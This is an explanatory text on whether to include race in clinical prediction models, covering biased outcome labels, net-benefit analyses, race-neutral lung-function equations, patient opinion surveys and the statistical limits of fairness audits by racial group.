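Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, asked whether developers who cannot get a better label should choose their inputs differently. They used the synthetic copy of the hospital's records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, and kept cost as the label. One model used all 150 inputs, including race, sex, age and past spending, and the other used only the 128 that described the patient's current health. At every program size, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more Black patients. Because the researchers removed race together with past spending and other inputs, the result does not show how much of the improvement came from removing race.

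### Why adding race can make a model worse

A familiar argument for keeping race in holds that more information cannot hurt on average. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove when this fails. Take two models that developers train on the same recorded label, one with race and one without. When race goes in, the average squared error against the true outcome changes by

V − 2C,

where V is the variance that race adds to the predictions among patients who are otherwise alike, and C is the covariance between the race-aware predictions and the true outcome among those same patients. With an accurate label, C equals V, so the error falls by V and adding race never hurts. If race is unrelated to the true outcome once the other inputs are known, C is zero and adding race always hurts. It hurts even more if race is related to the true outcome in the opposite direction from the label. Random mistakes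 in the label that have nothing to do with the patient do not upset the usual argument.

Suppose patients from two groups of equal size arrive at a hospital with the same symptoms, and 30% of each group need to be admitted. In the past, staff admitted 28% of group A and 20% of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need a bed | 30% | 30% |
| Patients whom staff admitted | 28% | 20% |
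| Race-blind estimate | 24% | 24% |
| Race-aware estimate | 28% | 20% |
| Shortfall against need, without / with race | 6 points / 2 points | 6 points / 10 points |

Adding race makes the model match past admissions perfectly but raises its average squared error, measured against need, from 36 to 52. If the hospital holds beds for patients with an estimate of at least 22%, both groups qualify under the race-blind model, but group B no longer qualifies under the race-aware model.

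With two groups, the formula implies that adding race lowers the average error only if the true gap between the groups is in the same direction as the recorded gap and more than half as large. Here the recorded gap is eight points, so race would help on average if group B's need were below 26%. Even then, adding race could make group B's estimate worse. If its need were 25%, the race-blind estimate would be one point too low and the race-aware estimate five points too low, so only group A's estimate would improve.

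### Emergency admissions in Boston

Licoppe and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. For *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, they trained two neural networks on 263,347 visits to a Boston hospital's emergency department and tested them on another 112,864. Both networks used the patient's main complaint, vital signs, urgency score, age, sex and manner of arrival, and one also used race. The label was whether the patient was admitted.

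| | Admitted | Sensitivity, without / with race | Specificity, without / with race |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43.4% | 0.647 / 0.654 | 0.829 / 0.821 |
| Black | 28.6% | 0.535 / 0.432 | 0.886 / 0.929 |
| Hispanic | 25.0% | 0.489 / 0.389 | 0.899 / 0.943 |
| Everyone | 37.2% | 0.613 / 0.592 | 0.859 / 0.871 |

Overall accuracy was 76.75% with or without race. Among Black patients in the test set, adding race led the model to flag about 735 fewer people whom staff had admitted and about 774 fewer whom staff had sent home. Measured against the label, the first change lowers accuracy and the second raises it, so the two nearly cancel out. When the researchers shuffled the race entries among patients in a racially balanced version of the data, these shifts largely disappeared, so the race variable was causing them.

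The race-aware model had learned that staff admitted Black and Hispanic patients less often than White patients with similar complaints and vital signs. The data cannot show whether staff should have admitted more of them. The study has no record of what happened to patients after they went home, such as deaths or return visits, or of which patients refused a bed or insisted on one. Some of the gap may reflect milder illness that the inputs do not capture. Still, staff judged the 735 ill enough to admit. If staff were holding Black patients to a stricter standard, these were probably among the clearer cases.

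### Family history in colorectal cancer

Zink and colleagues studied family history of colorectal cancer, an input that is less reliable for Black participants. Obermeyer, a co-author, can consistently criticize a cost label and defend race adjustment elsewhere. The study used data from 77,836 adults in the southern United States, 69% of them Black, recruited mainly at community health centers. Black participants had a higher cancer rate than White participants but were less likely to report a relative with colorectal cancer (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say they did not know (7.2% against 4.4%).

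Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have the same cancer risk. In each group, 200 people have an affected relative and a 10% risk, and the other 800 have a 2% risk. Staff have recorded every affected relative in group A but only a quarter of those in group B.

| People with no recorded family history | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 800 | 950 |
| Cancers among them | 16 | 31 |
| Actual risk | 2.0% | 3.3% |
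| Race-blind estimate | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Race-aware estimate | 2.0% | 3.3% |

Each group has 36 cancers, but a blank family history is less reassuring in group B. If doctors offer screening at a predicted risk of 3%, the race-blind model would lead them to offer it to nobody without a recorded family history. The race-aware model would lead them to offer it to all 950 people in group B without one, including the 31 who will develop cancer. But 800 of those 950 have a real risk of only 2%, so a hospital would do better still to ask everyone properly about their relatives.

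In the cohort, a reported family history raised the odds of cancer within ten years by 74% for White participants and made no difference for Black participants (an odds ratio of 0.98). Zink and colleagues built a race-blind model and a race-aware one that let the weight on family history differ by race. The race-blind model predicted too little risk for Black participants and too much for White participants, and the race-aware model was better calibrated for both. Black participants made up 74.4% of the half of the cohort that the race-aware model ranked as higher risk, compared with 66.1% under the race-blind model. The race-aware model ranked patients only slightly better overall, with an AUC of 0.613 compared with 0.606.

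The results support adding race here, but bad records of family history probably explain only part of them. If Black and White participants were equally likely to have an affected relative, missing entries would lower the odds ratio only from 1.74 to about 1.7, so false reports, chance or something else must account for most of the fall to 0.98. Most of the shift in the high-risk group probably also has a source other than bad records, because the race-aware model gave Black participants 38% higher odds of cancer even when they reported no family history, and only about one participant in fifteen reported any. Zink and colleagues attribute the higher odds to several causes, including access to care and environment. They also warn that race adjustment may not help when the label is biased. Their own label was relatively sound because it included cancers from state registries and death records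 as well as surveys.

### A measured event or someone's decision

A reader who meets a new model can ask whether its outcome is a measured event or somebody's decision.

| Outcome label | What must happen for a case to count | What the label misses |
|---|---|---|
| Death | The patient dies | Almost nothing |
| Cancer on a biopsy | A doctor orders a biopsy, which finds cancer | Cancer in people whom nobody tested |
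| Recorded diagnosis | The patient sees a doctor, who recognizes the illness | Illness in people who get less care |
| Hospital admission | Staff offer a bed and the patient accepts | Need that staff overlooked |
| Medical cost | The patient receives care that someone bills for | Untreated illness |

Labels further down the table require more people to act before an illness is recorded, so more of any racial difference in those labels may come from these people's actions. Even biopsy results depend on which patients were sent for a biopsy. Faulty instruments can also distort *measured* outcomes, as with pulse oximeters. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, warns that every type of label can be biased and asks dataset makers to flag labels that rest on individual discretion or on a proxy.

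Some models in the dispute over race predict illness, while others predict outcomes that depend partly on care. The kidney equations predict a filtration rate that researchers measured directly, and PREVENT predicts heart attacks, strokes and heart failure, which usually bring people to a hospital. The old birth calculator predicted whether a woman would deliver vaginally, which depends partly on when her doctor decides to operate. Predicting illness does not settle whether race belongs in a model, since the kidney multiplier failed in Britain even though its outcome was a measurement. If the outcome depends on care, that is a strong reason to leave race out until someone finds a better outcome to predict.

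When the outcome is measured accurately, adding race can correct large errors. In the diabetes example from Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, whose data include laboratory tests, a race-blind model gave a slim 30-year-old Asian patient a risk of 1.15%, below the 1.5% screening threshold. The observed rate among such patients was close to 2%. If the label had been a doctor's diagnosis, everyone with undiagnosed diabetes would have counted as healthy, and a race term would have lowered the estimates for any group whose diabetes doctors tended to miss.

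The inputs that predict a label can reveal that the label depends on care. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury all predicted stroke. None of these is relevant to stroke, but each is a sign that a patient uses a lot of health care.

### Why an audit can pass a harmful model

If the recorded outcome is wrong in one group, a stratified evaluation is wrong there too. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, 200 of whom are ill. Doctors have diagnosed 180 of the ill people in group A and 100 in group B, and the model has learned to predict diagnoses.

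| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed cases | 180 | 100 |
| Cases the model predicts | 180 | 100 |
| Diagnosed cases the model flags | 126 (70%) | 70 (70%) |
| Undiagnosed cases the model flags | 2 of 20 | 10 of 100 |
| All ill people the model flags | 128 of 200 (64%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

An auditor who has only the diagnoses finds perfect calibration and a sensitivity of 70% in both groups, and approves a model that misses three in five of the ill people in group B. A better model that predicted 150 cases in group B would appear to overestimate risk by 50%, and recalibrating it to the records would undo the improvement.

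*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) shows that if label errors are equally common in every group, a model with equal error rates against the label also has equal sensitivity against the truth. If the errors are more common in one group, a model can look fair on the recorded labels while being unfair on the true ones. An auditor cannot determine from the labels alone which situation applies. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* suggests using race for audits instead of predictions, but both of its models were well calibrated against admissions in every racial group, so both would have passed a calibration audit.

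Leaving race out of a model offers limited protection against biased labels. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) added errors to one group's labels in standard test datasets, most of them from outside medicine. The errors reduced fairness most when the other inputs strongly revealed group membership, as they often do in health records. When the labels were accurate, having few people from a disadvantaged group in the training data had no clear effect on fairness. But even fairly weak label bias could leave the group worse off than if developers had excluded its records from training. Collecting more records from an underserved group, as is often recommended, can therefore harm that group if nobody checks the labels first.

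*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the 2019 cost algorithm would have passed a conventional validity check. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they compared its scores with diagnoses, blood pressure and laboratory results rather than with cost. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend measuring the true outcome in a smaller sample when measuring it in everyone would be too expensive. In the example, the hospital could test 200 randomly chosen people from each group, whether or not a doctor suspected illness. It would find about 40 ill people in each group, a rate of 20% with a margin of error of about six percentage points. That is consistent with group A's recorded rate of 18% but not with group B's 10%.

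## Whether better estimates lead to better decisions

A hospital that measures the right outcome and adds race to its model may get more accurate risk estimates. Patients benefit only if those estimates lead to better decisions. If a man's estimated ten-year risk of a heart attack rises from 15% to 18%, his doctor gives the same advice, because both figures are well above the cutoff for recommending a statin.

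### What a changed decision is worth

On the earlier scale for net benefit, one unit is the benefit of treating someone who would otherwise have the disease, and the burden of treating anyone equals the decision threshold t. Treating a person whose risk is r is therefore worth, on average,

r − t.

In the earlier two-group example, with a threshold of 7.5%, treating someone with a 12% risk gains 0.045 units, and treating someone with a 5% risk loses 0.025. Under the race-blind model, doctors treated everyone, including the 60% of patients with a 5% risk, for a net benefit of 30 units per 10,000 patients. Under the race-aware model, they treated only the 40% with a 12% risk, for a net benefit of 180 units per 10,000.

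The difference of 150 units is the share of patients whose decision changes (60%) multiplied by the average distance between their risk and the threshold (2.5 points). A better estimate matters much only when both numbers are fairly large.

The earlier hospital diabetes example used another common version of net benefit, which subtracts false alarms weighted by t/(1 − t). That version equals this one divided by 1 − t, so the two rank models in the same order at any given threshold.

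### Three diseases with and without race

Poor calibration, like that of the breast cancer model without race, seems certain to harm patients. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much harm it does, using three race-aware models in clinical use: the older heart-risk equations and two National Cancer Institute tools, for breast and lung cancer.

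For heart disease and breast cancer, the researchers used a national health survey from 2011 to 2018 that combines interviews with laboratory tests. For lung cancer, they used about 54,000 participants in a screening trial. About 90% of the participants were White, so the researchers reweighted the records to match the age, sex and race of Americans aged 40 to 80.

They calculated race-blind estimates by averaging each person's race-aware estimates over the racial groups, weighting each group by the probability that someone with the same other inputs belongs to it, rather than by training new models. The race-blind estimates were too low for heart disease and lung cancer in Black people, too high for both cancers in Asian people, and too high for lung cancer in Hispanic people. Estimates for White people hardly changed.

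| | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Statin | Preventive drug | CT scan |
| Threshold | 7.5% over ten years | 1.67% over five years | 2.0% over five years |
| People who get the same decision either way | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Net benefit of the race-blind model, per 10,000 people | 388 | 11 | 158 |
| Extra net benefit from race, per 10,000 people | 2.0 | 0.49 | 1.76 |
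| Average distance from the threshold among people whose decision changes | About 1 point | About 0.2 points | About 0.4 points |

The last row follows from the figures for changed decisions and extra net benefit. Adding race to the heart model improves on the race-blind version by about half a percent. Black people gained most from the heart model, Asian people from the breast cancer model and Hispanic people from the lung cancer model, but no group gained more than 17 units per 10,000 from any of them. Adding or removing race also barely changed net benefit in the earlier results for colorectal cancer and for urinary infections in children.

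### Why the gains are small near a threshold

Adding race changes almost everyone's estimate, but it changes the decision only for people whose two estimates fall on opposite sides of the treatment threshold. If the estimates differ by two percentage points, those people's true risk must be within two points of the threshold, where the expected benefits and harms of treatment are nearly equal.

The loss from a wrong estimate shrinks faster than the error. Suppose 3% of patients fall in each percentage point of risk around the threshold. An error of two points gives 6% of patients the wrong decision, with an average loss of one point each, for a total of 6 units per 10,000 patients. An error of one point gives 3% of patients the wrong decision, with an average loss of half a point each, for a total of 1.5 units, a quarter as much.

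Coots and colleagues made some assumptions that probably overstate what race adds. They treated the race-aware estimates as correct, so adding race could only help. But the heart equations overestimated risk in every racial group, so the real gain from race could be smaller or even negative. Developers of race-blind models also usually look for new predictors to replace race, as they did for PREVENT, but the study could not do this. Where the outcome label undercounts illness in one group, using race could make decisions worse.

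Other assumptions may understate how much including race matters. The researchers gave correct treatment the same value for everyone, so race would matter more if one group benefited more from early treatment. Varying the value by age would have changed little, because the race-aware and race-blind models picked people of nearly the same ages. The researchers also used one threshold per disease, whereas the current statin guideline has several, and a different estimate can change the advice at each one.

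The breast cancer result is the least secure. The survey did not record how many close relatives had had the disease, so the researchers filled in family history at random, using national rates for each racial group.

A small gain per person can add up. Two units per 10,000 people come to 2,000 units in a population of ten million, the equivalent of 2,000 people getting a treatment they need with no downside. But a better risk estimate cannot correct unequal care afterward. Coots and colleagues note that Black women in the United States develop breast cancer less often than White women but die from it at a 40% higher rate.

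### When there is not enough treatment

If a treatment is scarce, the cutoff depends on how many people can have it. Coots and colleagues considered a case in which only people with a heart risk above 12%, the riskiest quarter, could get statins. Adding race then raised net benefit among Black people by about 80 units per 10,000, from about 533. A statin becomes worthwhile at a risk of 7.5%, so a wrong decision about someone near 12% loses much more benefit than one about someone near 7.5%.

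A gain for one group can be a loss for another. Suppose extra nursing is worthwhile for anyone with a risk above 2%, and that of 10,000 patients, 4,000 have a 12% risk and 6,000 have a 5% risk.

| | Places for the 12% group | Places for the 5% group | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough places, with or without race | 4,000 | 6,000 | 580 |
| 4,000 places, race-blind model | 1,600 | 2,400 | 232 |
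| 4,000 places, race-aware model | 4,000 | 0 | 400 |

Adding race to the model does not help when there are enough places, because everybody qualifies. With only 4,000 places, a program using the race-blind model has to choose by lot, since the model gives all patients the same estimate. Adding race then raises net benefit by 168 units. The higher-risk group gains 240, and the lower-risk group loses 72 because 2,400 people no longer get nursing that would have helped them.

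### Helping a patient choose or sharing out something scarce

Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, argue that race raises different ethical questions in non-polar decisions, such as whether to take a statin, than in polar ones, a distinction the GUIDE panel later used. A polar decision is positively polar when a high score brings something desirable, such as a bed in intensive care, and negatively polar when it brings something the patient would rather avoid, such as involuntary commitment, quarantine or an investigation for child abuse.

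Paulus and Kent think fairness becomes an issue when people have competing claims. Two patients deciding about statins are not competing, so leaving out a predictive race term only makes the advice worse. For polar decisions, where claims do compete, they compare using race to using it in lending. A bank might predict defaults better by using applicants' race, but it would still be wrong to do so. Paulus and Kent think similar principles presumably apply when hospitals ration care.

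They describe two ways to make a polar decision fairer. Developers can exclude race and its proxies and use only well-established causes of the outcome. This rules out most complex machine-learning models, because they can infer race from other data. Alternatively, developers can use any inputs, compare how much each group receives, and adjust the thresholds. The choice depends on whether the aim is to treat individuals alike regardless of race or to reduce inequality between groups.

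The results of Coots and colleagues are awkward for this argument, because they imply that race adds little to the decisions where Paulus and Kent find it acceptable and most to those where they find it objectionable. In the nursing example, the sicker group loses 240 units when race is left out. If that group is also the disadvantaged one, a rule meant to protect it from discrimination does it considerable harm. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many American states did use race to allocate scarce drugs, on the principle of equal treatment for equal risk. Kent also co-authored the study by Coots and colleagues, which recommends more care over both including and omitting race when treatment is rationed.

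The distinction between polar and non-polar decisions is hard to apply when doctors use the same result for both. They use estimated kidney function to set drug doses, which is non-polar, and to decide who may join the transplant list, which is polar.

### Basu's argument from equality of opportunity

Net benefit adds up health without regard to who gets it. The health economist Anirban Basu instead defends race terms on the basis of equality of opportunity. In this framework, as described in Healthcare Economist's *Should race/ethnicity variables should be used in developing clinical prediction algorithms?* (2023), a person's outcomes depend partly on effort and partly on circumstances largely outside their control, such as race and parents' income. Basu treats race as a social category, so his defense does not rely on biology.

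*Use of race in clinical algorithms* (Basu, 2023) distinguishes diagnostic models, which describe a patient's present condition, from prognostic models, which forecast a risk or the effect of a treatment. Basu concludes that leaving race out of a diagnostic model will perpetuate inequity and discrimination. If two people have equally poor kidney function but the formula rates one as healthier, that person loses the chance of treatment because of a circumstance they did not choose.

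Basu thinks race should be included in some prognostic models but not all. A forecast can depend on what patients do later, such as whether they finish a rehabilitation course, which racism and poverty affect. According to Healthcare Economist, Basu argues that expected differences in future effort should not decide who is offered treatment now. On this view, a hospital could not give a group fewer rehabilitation places because its members had been less likely to finish, even if the forecast was accurate and doing so would produce more health for the same money.

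Basu's argument is strongest where a direct measurement can show which estimate is right, as with kidney function. In Medical Xpress (2023), Basu writes that leaving race out increased the discrepancies between groups even after researchers added cystatin C. That holds for the equation that combines cystatin C with creatinine, but the equation that uses cystatin C alone leaves almost no gap, so a better test can remove the need to include race.

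### Lung tests without race

The dispute over lung tests is harder to settle because nobody doubts the measurement. Doctors measure how much air a patient breathes into a spirometer, in total and in the first second, and compare the results with the values expected in a healthy nonsmoker of the same age, sex and height. The 2012 equations for the expected values also used race. The equations that the American Thoracic Society and its European counterpart endorsed in 2023 instead average the expected values across racial groups.

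Suppose the older equations predict 3.6 liters for a Black man and 4.2 liters for a White man of the same age and height, and the new ones predict 4.0 liters for both. Doctors often treat a result below 80% of the predicted value as abnormal. If the Black man breathes out 3.0 liters, his result changes from 83% (normal) to 75% (abnormal). If the White man breathes out 3.3 liters, his result changes from 79% (abnormal) to 83% (normal).

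Undark's *The Downstream Effects of Fixing a Racist Lung Test* (2024) describes a worker who had severe symptoms but a normal lung test result while his record listed him as Black. When his doctors learned that one of his parents was White, they reprocessed the same test by "clicking one button from Black to White", as the lung specialist Aaron Baugh put it. The new result showed significant disability.

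Such changes are common among people who have lung tests. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* found that the new equations raised the rated severity of disease for 22.8% of Black patients and lowered it for 19.3% of White patients. At a safety-net hospital, *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* found fewer normal results among Black patients and more among White and Hispanic patients.

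Horsfall and colleagues cite projections of what would happen if everyone in the United States switched to the new equations. The table lists the main ones.

| What the lung result decides | Projected change for Black people | Projected change for White people |
|---|---|---|
| Disability pay for veterans | About $1.1 billion a year more (17%) | About $0.5 billion a year less (1%) |
| Moderate or severe impairment rating for workers exposed to dust or fumes | 638,000 more people (more than double) | 938,000 fewer people (down about a quarter) |
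| Failing the lung standard for firefighters | 754,000 more people | 1.27 million fewer people |
| Average wait for a lung transplant, 2020 list | 4.3 days shorter | 1.1 days longer |

The same lower spirometry reading that brings a Black veteran more money also keeps a Black applicant from getting a job. The firefighting figures exaggerate the practical effect because they count adults who would never apply, and the country has only about a million active firefighters. The transplant figures are out of date because the allocation score introduced in 2023 does not use spirometry to set priority.

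Race-neutral lung function results may lead surgeons to operate on fewer Black patients with lung cancer. Before removing part of a lung, surgeons check that the patient could breathe well enough with the rest. Horsfall and colleagues describe a study that gave American surgeons hypothetical cases. With race-neutral results, the share of Black patients referred for surgery fell from 79% to 53%. Some of the patients no longer referred would miss a treatment that could cure them, and others would avoid an operation their lungs could not withstand. Nicole Ramsey, a physician, told ConsultantLive that patients who were turned down might have done worse after surgery, but "we don't know".

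### Similar accuracy, different decisions

In the projections, the old and new equations' AUCs for predicting symptoms, hospital stays, new lung disease and death differed by about 0.01 at most, and neither set was consistently better. At the usual cutoff, the new equations caught more of the Black people who went on to have these problems, but also flagged more who did not. Among White and Hispanic people, the new equations caught fewer who went on to have these problems and flagged fewer who did not.

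The new lung equations would affect about the same share of people as the changes Coots and colleagues studied, but with larger consequences for each person. The projections reclassify breathing impairment for 12.5 million of 249 million people, or 5%, the same share as in the lung cancer model. Coots and colleagues found a large change in accuracy, whereas the new lung equations are about as accurate as the old ones. A patient just above a statin threshold gains almost nothing by crossing it, but the roughly 216,000 Black veterans who would benefit from the new equations would gain an average of about $5,100 a year each, and about 150,000 White veterans would lose about $3,500 each. These are polar decisions, in which a person prefers one outcome whatever the estimate, and nobody set the cutoffs at a point where the person would be indifferent.

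Researchers still disagree about whether the new classifications are more accurate. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* followed patients at one center. Black patients whom the new equations moved from normal to abnormal had a course similar to that of Black patients whom both sets of equations called abnormal. White patients who moved from abnormal to normal resembled those whom both called normal. These single-center results support the new equations. In *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity*, Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues (2025) also cite studies in which race-neutral equations predicted symptoms and hospital stays better. However, the near-identical AUCs in the national projections make a large advantage unlikely.

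Comparing a person's lung function with the average may be the wrong way to judge disability or fitness for a job. Khazanchi and colleagues note that the 1974 asbestos study, which helped to put race adjustments into spirometers, also found no racial difference in the breathing capacity needed for a given level of exertion. If so, a worker's fitness for a job depends on how much air the worker can move, regardless of what is normal for the worker's race. But spirometry predicts exercise capacity poorly. In early studies, doctors' estimates based on it differed from the measured value by as much as 150%. Khazanchi and colleagues want raters to give more weight to symptoms and everyday function, and to stop letting small changes in a lung result move people from one level of disability pay to another.

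Institutions differ in which lung-function equations they use. Most American hospitals still use race-corrected spirometers, according to NEJM's podcast series *Intention to Treat* (2026). Khazanchi and colleagues reported in 2025 that some programs of the Department of Veterans Affairs and of two federal workplace safety agencies still required race-based equations. So did the current edition of the American Medical Association's impairment guide, which most states use for workers' compensation, although its editors had adopted a change in 2024. Khazanchi and colleagues recommend offering new ratings to people who were underpaid because of the old equations, much as kidney patients had transplant waiting time restored. They would phase in the change for workers who would lose money, but they deny that the old ratings were more correct.

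### The harms that net benefit leaves out

Critics of race terms also worry that they cause stigma, reduce trust and reinforce the belief that races differ by nature. Coots and colleagues acknowledge these concerns but do not put a value on them. In their results, adding race to the heart model gains 0.0002 units per person, and the burden of taking a statin is 0.075 units. Leaving race out would therefore be better if the average harm per person from using it were more than about 1/375 of the burden of taking a statin.

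The margin is wider when treatment is scarce. In the statin-rationing example, adding race benefited Black people by about 0.008 units each, so the average harm to them would have to exceed about a tenth of the burden of a statin to outweigh that benefit.

*Public Opinion on Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms* (Diao, Movva and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how patients feel. It analyzed answers from 1,750 American adults to a national survey in September 2024. About 80% preferred that their doctor use all available information, including race, and 20% wanted race left out. The phrase "all available information" may have made the first option more attractive, but a similar 22% agreed when the question was reversed to say that a doctor should never use their race in clinical care.

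Opposition was more common in the groups that these adjustments most often affect. About 30.4% of Hispanic adults and 28.8% of Black adults wanted race excluded, compared with about 17% of Asian and White adults. Most people in every group accepted its use, so a doctor who leaves race out to preserve trust may be going against what most patients say they want.

Respondents were much less uncomfortable with doctors using race when the doctors were open about it. Only 8.3% were uncomfortable if the doctor explained how and why race was used, but 31.3% were uncomfortable if the doctor used it without asking. 8.6% said that anyone had ever told them their race had played a part in a medical decision. Doctors can't tell patients about a race adjustment they don't know their spirometer is making, so such adjustments are close to the worst case for trust.

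Replacing race with social information, such as a neighborhood index, may make more patients uneasy, even if it reassures critics of race adjustment. For a hypothetical cancer model, 8.8% of respondents were uncomfortable with race as an input, 22.3% with ZIP code and 39.3% with income.

The survey measured opinions about hypothetical situations among people who use the internet and understand English well. It did not test whether people who learn that a model used their race avoid care, refuse treatment or come to see race as biology. Diao and colleagues say that patients' preferences are not enough to justify including or excluding race.

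The clearest documented harm outside the clinic comes from a 1990s lawsuit over lung damage that Black workers at an Owens Corning asbestos plant in Baltimore tried to join. Khazanchi and colleagues recount that the company used medical guidelines to argue that these workers did not meet the race-specific criteria for impairment. A Maryland judge rejected the race-based limits in 1999, reversing his own earlier guidance. The doctors who wrote the guidelines were trying to define normal lungs, and a calculation of net benefit for their patients would not have counted the company's later use of that definition in court.

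## What can make a stratified evaluation misleading

To learn whether a model harms one group, a hospital has to measure the model's results in that group. The measurement can be misleading when the outcome label is biased, when too few patients in the group have the outcome, or when race records are missing, late or inaccurate.

### Too few patients with the outcome

In the earlier diabetes example, the model caught 56% of group B's 150 complications, with a margin of error of about 8 points. A smaller hospital with 100 patients in group B would see about 15 complications. The same sensitivity would have a margin of about 25 points there, so the true figure could be anywhere from 31% to 81%. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of complications, so halving it takes four times as many.

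An auditor can work out in advance how small a gap the data could reveal. If a patients in group A and b patients in group B have the outcome, and the model's sensitivity is s, the smallest gap that a standard test would detect four times out of five is about

2.8 × √( s(1 − s) × (1/a + 1/b) ).

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false findings to 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of finding a real gap. The table assumes an overall sensitivity of 66% and 400 complications in group A, as in the earlier example.

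| Patients in group B | Complications in group B | Margin of error around 56% | Smallest gap the audit would usually detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 25 points | 35 points |
| 333 | 50 | 14 points | 20 points |
| 1,000 | 150 | 8 points | 13 points |
| 4,000 | 600 | 4 points | 9 points |

The hospital in the example measured a gap of 14 points. With only 15 complications in group B, an audit would detect a true gap of that size about one time in five. Even if the model performed equally well in both groups, the smaller hospital would by chance measure a difference of about 10 points on average, in one direction or the other.

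Runquist notes that the evidence on racial bias in health care AI is deepest for Black patients and has gaps for other groups. Small sample sizes are probably part of the reason.

### Clean results that mean little

*KAISEN*, the July 2026 study of audit procedures, starts from the problem that a clean result has several possible explanations. The model may treat the groups alike, the groups may be too small to show a difference, or the auditor may have examined the wrong inputs. The researchers generated artificial patients, 12,000 for each of 16 diseases, so they knew where the problems were. They measured the gap between groups as the difference in sensitivity or in false alarm rates, whichever was larger.

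The size of a gap was a poor guide to whether it was statistically significant. The gap between racial groups averaged 27 points and was significant in 11 of the 16 diseases. The gap between people with and without enough food averaged only 18.5 points but was significant in all 16. The smallest of the five racial groups had about nine people with the disease, while the smaller of the two food groups had about 123. The gap between age groups averaged 11 points and was never significant, but the data could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more. A report of "no significant difference by age" would therefore be accurate but would not show that the gap was small.

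The researchers say an audit needs about 8,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a five-point gap. In their simulation, 8,000 gave a 73% chance, so the requirement is closer to 9,500. With 500 patients in each group, the chance was 9%. Half of the groups in the study had 308 test patients or fewer.

The procedure also checks for causes by changing the inputs that the auditor believes are proxies for group membership and measuring how far the predictions move. When the researchers supplied the right inputs, this check identified the cause in all 144 test cases. They then supplied unrelated inputs in 48 cases where a proxy was distorting the predictions. The check returned "no material disparity" in 36 of these cases and wrongly identified the outcome labels as the cause in the other 12. Auditors of a real race-blind model with thousands of inputs could easily choose the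 wrong inputs too, because nobody has a full list of the inputs that carry information about race.

Reporting a single measure can mislead too. Recalibrating the model separately for each group improved calibration in 33 of 48 runs but narrowed the gap in error rates in only 19. A hospital that cares about missed cases could mistake the better calibration for a better service. The calibration error in the worst risk band was about five times the average, although some of that difference is probably due to chance, since many bands must have held only a few patients.

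Checks after deployment had similar trouble. At the study's reference setting, the monitoring method caught 40 of 48 simulated failures, after an average delay of about 3,000 patients, and gave 27 false alarms. All 27 false alarms came from one of the three simulated populations, and seven of the eight missed failures came from another. An alarm that a vendor tunes on one hospital's patients may therefore behave quite differently elsewhere.

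These figures come from artificial data, so they do not show how often real audits fail. But the effect of small groups follows from arithmetic that applies to any hospital.

### Pooling and minimum sizes

A hospital can get more events by combining several years of records, if its patients and practices have not changed much. It can also combine its data with other hospitals', if they all record race the same way. Merging small groups into one category is easier, but the result may not be accurate for any of them.

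Statisticians often use partial pooling, which moves a small group's result toward the overall result according to how uncertain it is. Suppose the smaller hospital measures a sensitivity of 56% in group B and 66% overall, and earlier audits suggest that true group sensitivities typically differ from the overall figure by about 8 points. With 15 complications in group B, the random error in its result is about 13 points. The weight on that result is then 8² / (8² + 13²), or about 0.27, and the pooled estimate is about 63%. Pooled estimates are, on average, closer to the truth than raw ones. But partial pooling shrinks real gaps as well as chance ones, most of all in the smallest groups, so an auditor should publish the raw result beside the pooled estimate.

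Many audits set a minimum group size and skip any group below it. The minimum should count only patients with the outcome, because a group of 1,000 patients would have about 150 cases of a complication that affects 15% of people but only about ten of one that affects 1%. The model may still perform poorly for a skipped group. The procedure in *KAISEN* flags groups that are too small instead of testing them, so the audit at least shows which groups it did not test.

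### Race records that arrive late

An audit by race leaves out patients whose race is not yet in the data. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) studied 5.3 million adults from more than 1,000 American primary care practices. The practices send their records to a national registry that dates each update, so the researchers could see what an auditor would have known at any time.

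The registry received race data late for 73% of patients, and at least 60 days late for more than half. The study's figures imply that the data were late for about 75% of White patients, 73% of Black patients and 67% of Hispanic patients. These differences are modest. The larger problem is that patients with late records were older and sicker and saw doctors more often, so an early audit covers an unusually healthy part of each group.

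The researchers then recalculated how common six diagnoses, tests and procedures were in each group in the first quarter of 2018. Right after the quarter ended, 41% of the 1.8 million patients had no recorded race.

| | Average error in a group's rate | Average error in the gap between two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes diagnosis | 0.8 points | 0.6 points |
| Hypertension diagnosis | 1.5 points | 1.1 points |
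| Electrocardiogram | 3.9 points | 2.1 points |
| Blood sugar test (HbA1c) | 4.8 points | 1.3 points |

The early rates were too low in almost every group, so the errors partly canceled when the researchers compared groups, but some gaps still disappeared. In Arkansas, an early audit would have found almost no difference in hypertension between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, while the complete records showed a gap of more than five points. For individual practices, 13% of the early estimates were wrong by more than ten points.

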